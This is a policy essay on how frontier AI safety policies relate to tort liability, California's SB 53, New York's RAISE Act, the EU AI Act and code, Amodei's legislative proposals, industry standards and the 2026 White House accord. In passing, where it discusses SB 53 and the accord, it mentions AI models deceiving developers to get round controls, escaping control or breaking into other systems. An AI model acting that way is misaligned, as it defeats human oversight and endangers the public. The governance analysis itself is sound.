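Someone who suffers harm can sue a developer for negligence even if they never read its policy or bought its product. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the harm. According to Wildeford's summary, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, argues that existing law could apply if a developer carelessly lets its AI create a damaging computer worm, if its system causes harm while pursuing a goal, or if it omits reasonable safeguards against misuse.

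When courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, they often treat what similar companies do as evidence, but a company can follow common practice and still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, their crews could have heard the forecast and taken shelter, but few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

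Nearly all the policies in METR's comparison cover the security of model weights, so a developer that left its weights almost unprotected would be well below common practice. Fewer of them include conditions for halting development, so a plaintiff would find it much harder to argue that every reasonable developer stops training when its safeguards are not ready in time, though after *The T.J. Hooper* a court could still reach that conclusion.

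A developer's own policy is of limited use as evidence of negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court refused to treat the breach of an internal rule as negligence where the rule demanded more than ordinary care. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by having no rules. A developer could argue that its pause clause also demands more than ordinary care, but it would have more trouble discounting its own test results. Under the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss, or *c* < *ph* in the terms used earlier, so a report in which the developer itself estimates *p* could be the plaintiff's best evidence.

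A negligence claim can usually be brought only after someone has been harmed. The victim of a biological attack would also have to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, and the developer would blame the attacker. If the attack killed thousands, the developer might be unable to pay the damages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

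### Why a lawyer might prefer vague wording

A developer can reduce several of these risks by promising less precisely. Compare two ways in which it might describe the same weapons filters.

| Possible claim | "We run weapons filters on every public model" | "We aim to maintain strong protections against misuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or reliance | Definite enough to enforce if someone accepted it or relied on it | Probably too indefinite |
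| Consumer deception | False if the filters are off | Hard to prove false |
| Securities | Misleading if the filters are off and investors would care | Probably aspirational |
| Negligence | Some evidence of what the developer thought necessary | Little evidence, but the duty of reasonable care remains |

Heavier penalties for broken promises can make voluntary policies less informative, because a developer is free not to promise anything. Suppose a precise promise to keep its filters running would bring a developer trust from customers and recruits worth $40 million more than vague wording would, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will break the promise. If breaking it would add $300 million in legal liability, the expected cost is $30 million and the precise promise is worth making. If breaking it would add $600 million, the expected cost is $60 million and the developer would choose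 the vague wording.

Concern about liability may have influenced the vaguer opening of Anthropic's current policy, but the company gave other reasons for the rewrite, and nothing it has published shows that lawyers drove it. A company worried about lawsuits might well make most of its exact promises about procedure, as Anthropic did, because it can largely control whether it publishes a report on time but can't be sure of meeting a demanding security standard.

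Vague wording also hurts developers, because customers, recruits and regulators comparing two of them can't give either much credit for "strong protections". Obsolete asked Anthropic in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A developer that has already loosened its promises may need more exact wording than its rivals to be believed.

It is unclear whether the benefits of trust outweigh the legal risk. Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but Wang and Soni report that it also called the returns on its safety spending uncertain and did not disclose the amount.

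## How the instrument differs from regulation, and laws that make the policy binding

Legislatures can require developers to make safety commitments, while courts can only hold developers liable for breaking some of the promises they have already made. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks under published policies, and several other legislatures have since imposed similar requirements. In California, a developer that breaks its own policy can now face a civil penalty.

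### A voluntary policy beside ordinary regulation

Medical device regulation is an example of ordinary regulation that already applies to AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices containing AI by early 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI.

| Question | Voluntary safety policy | Medical device regulation |
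|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The developer | Congress and the FDA |
| Whom does it cover? | The developer that wrote it | Every company that sells devices in the United States |
| Who finds the facts? | The developer, sometimes with a reviewer it has invited | The maker submits evidence and the FDA reviews it |
| Who punishes? | Nobody in particular, though staff, customers and the public may react | The FDA can withdraw authorisation or order a recall, and courts can impose penalties |
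| Who can change it? | The developer, sometimes on the day it decides to | Congress, or the FDA after public consultation |

The companies complain most about coverage, because a careful developer's policy does not restrain careless developers. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments were also slow to publish any policy. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Dario Amodei's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

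A medical device maker, like an AI developer, does most of its own testing. But the FDA can refuse to authorise a device if the evidence doesn't convince it, whereas an AI developer can still release a model when it doubts its own evidence.

Rost judges accountability by whether outsiders can observe what an organisation does, make it justify itself to a competent body, and impose consequences if it falls short. He finds that the FDA's regime meets all three criteria. Anthropic's Risk Reports let outsiders observe a good deal, and METR's reviews have made the company answer some hard questions, but the only consequence METR can impose is bad publicity.

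A developer can change its own safety policy too easily, whereas an agency can take years to change a regulation. The FDA has partly solved the problem of slow change for AI medical devices. A maker can submit a plan describing the software changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A developer's safety policy could work similarly, with an outside body approving in advance the kinds of amendment the developer may make alone.

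### Rules that firms write and the state enforces

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a mixture of the two columns in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Each company would write safety rules to suit its own operations. A government agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax, and public-interest groups could comment on them. The company would employ its own inspectors, whose head would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled them. Breaking an approved rule would be illegal.

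Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each company better than general ones and to change more quickly. He also expected inspectors inside a company to see more than a government inspector who visits occasionally. But he recognised that companies might write rules that helped them evade the purpose of the law, and that an agency would struggle to examine a separate rulebook for every firm. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so an agency could easily read all their policies, but it would find them much harder to judge because the developers know more about their models than any agency does.

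Braithwaite later wrote *Responsive Regulation* (1992) with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. They recommend that a regulator enforcing rules of this kind start with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to prosecution and, finally, the loss of a company's licence. Companies cooperate with the mild measures because they know that severe ones can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to see the regulator's information and be able to bring cases themselves, since an agency that deals only with an industry may come to share its views.

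*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, examines a looser arrangement in which the state requires firms to plan how they will control a hazard, rather than telling them what equipment to use or setting a limit on the harm they cause. American food regulators, for example, require some producers to identify where food could become contaminated, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records showing that they stayed within those limits.

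Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when firms differ too much for a single technical rule and the state can't easily measure the harm. Frontier AI fits the second condition well because nobody can observe a small change in the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator therefore can't set a limit on that chance and measure whether a developer exceeds it.

But management-based regulation also depends on regulators who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and works best when firms benefit from planning well. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. The law can still work because a company that studies its use of chemicals may find ways to save money. A developer that plans carefully for a halt is unlikely to find that halting is profitable, so a duty to plan would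 achieve little without a duty to follow the plan.

### California's SB 53

California's law includes both duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, shows that the legislature borrowed the form of the safety framework from the companies. The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some weren't reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

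The main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, when it uses outside assessors and how it manages its internal use of models.

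The law requires a framework to cover these subjects but lets the company decide what to say about them. The company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, for example, but can set them wherever it likes, and it doesn't have to include a pause clause. The agency Braithwaite proposed would have sent back a framework that was too lax, but no California agency has to approve a framework before it takes effect.

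The legislature did define catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

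The definition also limits arguments about marginal risk. A developer may disregard the danger from information that its model gives out if the public can already find much the same information from a source other than an AI model. The exception doesn't apply merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answers.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence therefore requires both honesty and reasonableness, which the court in *Mattei v. Hopper* treated as alternative standards for different kinds of contract. A developer can't excuse a reassuring but careless report by showing that its executives believed it.

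A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. This requirement would have made it harder for Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report. The law treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, and doesn't use the phrase "general availability". Google might have tried to use that exception for its experimental release, but it would have had trouble explaining why an evaluation had to be open to the whole public.

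The developer can still amend its framework without anyone's consent. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore relax a safeguard on 1 June and tell the public on 30 June. Anthropic's RSP requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect but, unlike the law, doesn't require a justification.

Developers also supply most of the facts. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An incident that hurts nobody often falls outside the definition. For instance, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it led to death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count either, unless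 the model had deceived its own developer to get round its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk.

An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, the bill's sponsors dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Without audits, employees are the state's best independent source of information. Those responsible for managing critical safety risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. If they show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This protection doesn't extend to every employee who might notice a problem, although California's general whistleblower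 law covers others.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company with these duties. In the earlier illustration, continuing a training run was worth $300 million to the developer, so one penalty would hardly affect its decision. The law has no rule for counting violations, and a court might find many in a long breach, but it would need to find at least 300 for the penalties to equal the gain.

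SB 53's enforcement is weak by Ayres and Braithwaite's standards. California has no licence to withdraw, and public-interest groups can't sue under the law. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, but it couldn't take the dispute to court under SB 53. Unlike a voluntary policy, though, the law lets a judge decide what the developer's words mean if the attorney general sues. A company that reads its own clause too narrowly would then risk losing the argument in public.

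### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act started out much stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

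The final version of New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, but they still choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits, which California had dropped. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Annual audits should make it riskier for a developer to ignore its framework or exaggerate its compliance. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework has to pass a company that promised little and did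 it, so audits help most when the framework is already demanding.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in setting the content of the policy. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they pose to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil these duties.

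The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the part that resembles a conditional safety policy.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework and gives it to the EU's AI Office. The developer must set out measurable levels of risk, say which it considers acceptable and explain why. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin for error, and it must normally bring in independent evaluators. The chapter thus requires a pause clause, but the developer still has a large part in deciding what would trigger it.

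The code also lists some dangers that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation, and a company can't narrow that list by amending its own framework. When OpenAI signed, it agreed to assess harmful manipulation, three months after it had dropped the closely related risk of persuasion from its framework.

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Developer, on subjects the law lists | Developer, on subjects the law lists | The Act sets duties, the code sets the method, and the developer proposes what risk is acceptable |
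| Whom does it cover? | Large companies with models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Large companies with models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers of the most powerful models on the EU market |
| Who finds the facts? | Developer, with some protection for staff who report violations | Developer, with a state office overseeing it | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can demand information and run its own tests |
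| Who punishes? | Attorney general, up to $1 million a violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | European Commission, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can change the policy? | Developer, with published reasons | Developer | Developer, which must inform the AI Office |

The difference in penalties is very large for the biggest companies. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the $300 million in the illustration if the Commission were likely to impose it. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It fines companies for breaching the Act rather than their own frameworks, so a developer that broke its framework could still argue that it had met its legal duties by other means.

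### Why a binding policy may be a weaker one

A law that penalises companies for breaking their own rules gives them another reason to promise little. Suppose two developers covered by SB 53 train equally dangerous models and both continue when their safeguards are late. One had promised to halt in that case, and the other only to review the situation. Only the first has broken the law, even though both pose the same danger to the public.

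SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, which is a real gain, but they can still publish an undemanding one. Two other requirements discourage this. Developers must explain in the framework how they incorporate international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so a very weak framework might look bad beside those of their rivals. They must also publicly justify any later loosening of the text. A legislature could do more by setting a minimum standard for frameworks, as New York's original bill did for release decisions.

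Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from the RSP. In version 3.1 of the RSP, Anthropic says it will address legal requirements in separate documents where they exceed the policy or differ from it. It gives the meaning of "catastrophic risk" as an example. The RSP uses the term loosely for dangers such as threats to human existence, whereas SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic also wants to keep the RSP focused on the measures it considers most important.

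A developer can therefore breach one document without breaching the other. If Anthropic failed to publish a Risk Report on time, it would break a firm promise in the RSP, but it would violate its legal framework only if it had made a similar promise there. Conversely, although Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause from the RSP in February 2026, it has still agreed, as a signatory of the European code, not to proceed with a model covered by the code unless it finds the risks acceptable.

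thezvi regards the separate framework for SB 53 as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real". He worries that other companies could satisfy such a law with documents that reveal very little. The practice has a better side, though. If the RSP itself were legally binding, Anthropic would have a reason to remove its most ambitious plans from it. By keeping the documents apart, the company can announce goals that it might miss without exposing itself to a penalty. The cost is that the attorney general may be unable to enforce the promises that people outside the company care about most.

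The RSP may not be fully separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which describes much of the RSP. The attorney general could argue that publishing another document under a different name doesn't exempt the RSP. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has identified which document that is. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, because it covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk in any document. A false claim in a voluntary Risk Report could therefore violate SB 53 even if a broken promise in the RSP didn't.

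SB 53 probably does not explain the looser wording of version 3.0, even though that version appeared less than two months after the law took effect. Karnofsky had started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, months before the law passed, and Anthropic had less legal reason to weaken the RSP because it uses a separate compliance document. The developers most likely to write a weaker policy because of the law are probably those that use a single document as both their safety policy and their compliance document.

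### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei now wants the government to set many of the conditions itself. In his June essay, he explains that Anthropic supported transparency laws first because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so legislators might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, an independent body would test each powerful model, and the government could block its release if the risks were unacceptable.

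Anthropic published a legislative framework at the same time. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that accelerates AI development. In November Amodei extended the idea from released models to models that companies are still training or using internally. His five principles show the gap between Anthropic's voluntary practice and what he wants the law to require.

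| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes Risk Reports and has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or bodies it licenses, with power to block a release, a training run or internal use | Invites outside reviewers, who can't block anything |
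| Embedded evaluators | Access like that of employees, at every frontier company | Has begun to work with such evaluators |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve later ones, which an agency could extend | Is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pace of development | An agency blocks models that are too capable for their safeguards | Decides for itself, with promises to delay in two scenarios |

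The last principle would turn an if-then commitment into law. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, Amodei wants a qualified agency to set both the capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The agency could stop a model that exceeded a threshold without those safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. Anthropic's old pause clause worked similarly, but the company wrote the condition and judged whether a model met it.

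The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, since a law that binds all the leading American developers removes much of the objection to pausing. Anthropic had also written in the RSP that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments were good enough.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports. Companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, so a developer could not avoid liability just by meeting a weak legal standard.

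Amodei's proposals have critics on both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says they have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Hot Air argues that the few people qualified to audit AI companies are closely connected to Anthropic, so its friends would end up inspecting its rivals. The piece relies heavily on insinuation, but the shortage of independent experts is a real difficulty for any such law. His proposal would let the government employ the evaluators itself, which would help if it could recruit enough of them.

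Another complaint in the same piece is that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic would burden smaller companies because it sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 1 per cent of what today's leading models use. The framework Quartz describes has the same threshold but covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. It would exempt most small developers, though it might cover some fairly ordinary models made by large ones.

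Hot Air also objects that the law would bind American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Amodei's answer is to combine the law with tighter chip controls and protection against model theft. Whether that would succeed depends on how large the American lead is and how well the controls work, and a developer's safety policy can do little about either.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar responds that "Laws are better" than blog posts and promotes a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that mandatory risk reports would do much unless the law specifies who audits them and who decides whether they are adequate. SB 53 already has this problem because a developer can publish every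 document the law requires without having to persuade anyone that its safeguards are adequate.

### Voluntary policies as drafts for law

Companies can discover which rules work before a legislature makes them compulsory. If Congress had copied Anthropic's first RSP in 2023, it might have written into law a sixfold safety buffer that the company later admitted it couldn't measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

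Voluntary policies can also begin sooner. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument in September that AI is advancing quickly and laws take time, so companies should agree on standards while legislators work. Anthropic hopes its experience will show lawmakers how a law limiting the pace of development "might work in practice". SB 53 is the best evidence that company practice can inform law, because it required companies to write the kind of document that the leading ones had already been publishing for two years in California's case.

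But a legislature that copies a company's policy may also copy its weaknesses. SB 53 still lets the developer choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and amend the text. The company can also change its policy while legislators are still deciding. A legislature that used the RSP as its model in 2025 would have found a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but by late 2026 it would find a conditional promise to delay, unless it looked at Amodei's essays instead. Because laws change slowly, a law based on the earlier version would have kept both Anthropic's early mistakes and the pause clause.

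The more serious worry is that voluntary policies delay legislation by making it seem unnecessary. Some of METR's readers raised a similar concern in 2023, and the record since then is mixed. Karnofsky had suggested that regulation might be able to build on the policies from about 2026, and states have roughly followed that timetable. Congress has not passed a comparable law, but Stanton attributes this to President Trump's opposition and to Republicans who followed his lead. In 2025, some politicians also tried to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules, and they might well have done so even if no developer had published a safety policy.

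The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds support to this worry. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary. A government that dislikes regulation can point to such promises as evidence that it has acted. Amodei welcomed the accord but said that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". It is hard to know whether the companies' earlier promises made this outcome more likely, because the administration might otherwise have done nothing.

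Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Of two academics Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any new rules, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress wrote the current voluntary promises into a statute and barred the states from going further, developers could have fewer binding duties than they have now.

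## How the instrument differs from an industry standard

Developers don't have to wait for Congress to agree on common rules, because companies in many industries have written standards together. An industry standard has many drafters, applies in the same words to everyone who adopts it, and lets someone other than the adopter certify that the adopter conforms. Screw threads are a simple case. A bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both makers work to the same published dimensions, and a buyer can have either part measured. (The loosely worded legal standards that Kaplow contrasted with rules are something else, since an industry standard can be extremely exact.)

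A conditional safety policy, which one company writes and judges for itself, has none of these features.

### Three candidates for a standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest thing AI has to an ordinary industry standard. Two international standards organisations published it in December 2023. Experts from many countries drafted it, every adopter follows the same text, and independent firms audit adopters and issue certificates. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

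ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how a company manages AI. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks, assign clear responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The company sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. An auditor can confirm that a developer tests whether its models can help with biological weapons and follows its own procedure afterwards. But the standard sets no level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, so two developers with very different thresholds could both be certified.

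The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on how to set thresholds for severe risks, test models and choose safeguards. An industry standard would cover the same subjects, and several companies contribute to the reports. But a member can use as much or as little of a report as it likes, and because the reports only describe useful practices, nobody could certify that a company conforms to them.

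The remaining candidate for an industry standard is the overlap among the developers' own policies. In Seoul, companies accepted a common structure for these policies. Most have a heading for biological weapons, for example, but the wording under it, which METR collected in December 2025, varies widely.

| Policy and level | Whom the model helps | What the help must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
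| Google DeepMind, first level | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Someone with medium skill, such as a science education | Meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon |
| Microsoft, High (alternative) | Someone with a relevant PhD | Meaningful help in developing and delivering a novel weapon |
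| Magic, a start-up | A non-expert | The ability to synthesise a viable pandemic agent |

Developers define the same risk level differently and compare their models with different baselines. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes developing and delivering a known weapon significantly easier for a low-skilled person. OpenAI might rate that model only High, because it reserves Critical for models that help experts create dangerous new threats or that can do all the laboratory work without people. Meta asks whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe. If a free model already gave the same help, Meta could arguably conclude that its own model was below the threshold, while OpenAI would still have to compare its model with the tools available in 2021.

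The policies also differ in their tests and duties. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison state an intention to draw out a model's full ability during testing. Amazon's policy has conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, and Magic's has the reverse. A customer who learns that Amazon has complied with its policy therefore cannot tell whether the same conduct would have complied with Magic's.

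The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice is closer to a standard, because many parties helped draft it and every signatory accepts the same text. But each signatory still defines its own risk levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, so two signatories can set different thresholds.

### Responsible Care

Companies that share a standard may not follow it. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Every member had to adopt them, but at first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't punish those that failed to.

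In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type. They then compared members of the programme with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

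The incentives explain why this could happen. Suppose membership improves a company's reputation by $5 million a year and following the codes costs $3 million. A member that follows them gains $2 million, but one that joins and does nothing gains the full $5 million. If inspectors would catch and expel an idle member with a probability of 0.7, doing nothing would be worth only $1.5 million on average, and the company would do better to follow the codes. (These figures are invented.)

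The programme may have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas people downwind bear much of the harm from emissions. If so, an AI standard without sanctions might work fairly well at getting developers to protect their model weights, which are very valuable to them. It would probably work less well at getting them to pay for protection against a pandemic, since most of the victims would be other people.

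### The nuclear operators

American nuclear utilities built a much stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sent teams that included experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. INPO graded the plants and disclosed the grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face his peers. The industry's insurers also considered INPO's judgement, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could shut a reactor down.

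Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that the regulator was essential. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In 1987, the regulator ordered the plant to shut after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the regulator had forced attention to the problem.

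Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. The regulator also tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms, each exposed to the others' failures | Yes; one accident could turn the public against every plant | Largely; four nonprofits have already sued five developers together |
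| Little competition | Most had local monopolies | No; they compete for customers, staff and the lead |
| Inspection by peers | Regular, at every plant | Rare; Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 |
| Pressure from insurers | Yes | Little so far |
| A regulator that can stop the work | Yes | In Europe, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; no American agency has a comparable general power |
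| Agreed measures of performance | Yes, such as emergency shutdowns | Few, and strong models quickly outgrow the tests |

The lack of competition may be the hardest of these conditions for AI developers to reproduce. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by showing one in Georgia how it had fixed a valve, whereas Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment partly to avoid helping its rivals. Developers could partly avoid this problem by using inspectors who work for none of them. They can't create a regulator themselves, but they can ask for one, as Amodei has done.

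### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

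The accord resembles a standard in some ways, since six competitors agreed to the same text and an outside auditor assesses each of them. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A developer with weak controls that worked as planned would therefore pass. The signatories also haven't chosen a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They promise to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", so they evidently don't regard the accord as a finished standard.

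A company can also decline to sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended Trump's meeting with AI chief executives but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable and has no penalty for signatories that ignore it.

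The accord therefore resembles the early Responsible Care programme with an outside auditor added. This is an improvement, since the chemical companies' association took more than a decade to require outside certification. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to share the findings with the public or the other signatories. INPO's grades put pressure on companies partly because rival executives heard them. The six companies could copy this practice without a new law, perhaps by sharing the auditors' conclusions but not the technical evidence.

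### California's auditors without a standard

Three weeks before the accord, California enacted two laws on auditors of AI companies. Governor Newsom's office called the laws the first safeguards of their kind in the country, although Virginia had approved a law on independent verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

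The first law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential. A state agency must develop criteria for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending those that fall short. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. A company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, though an auditor that hopes for repeat business might still be lenient.

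AB 1405 sets minimum rules for all AI auditors. From 2029, they must register before auditing the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They can't assess their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. They must describe any gaps in the evidence they received. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must also report whether the company followed the internal safety standards that the audit covers.

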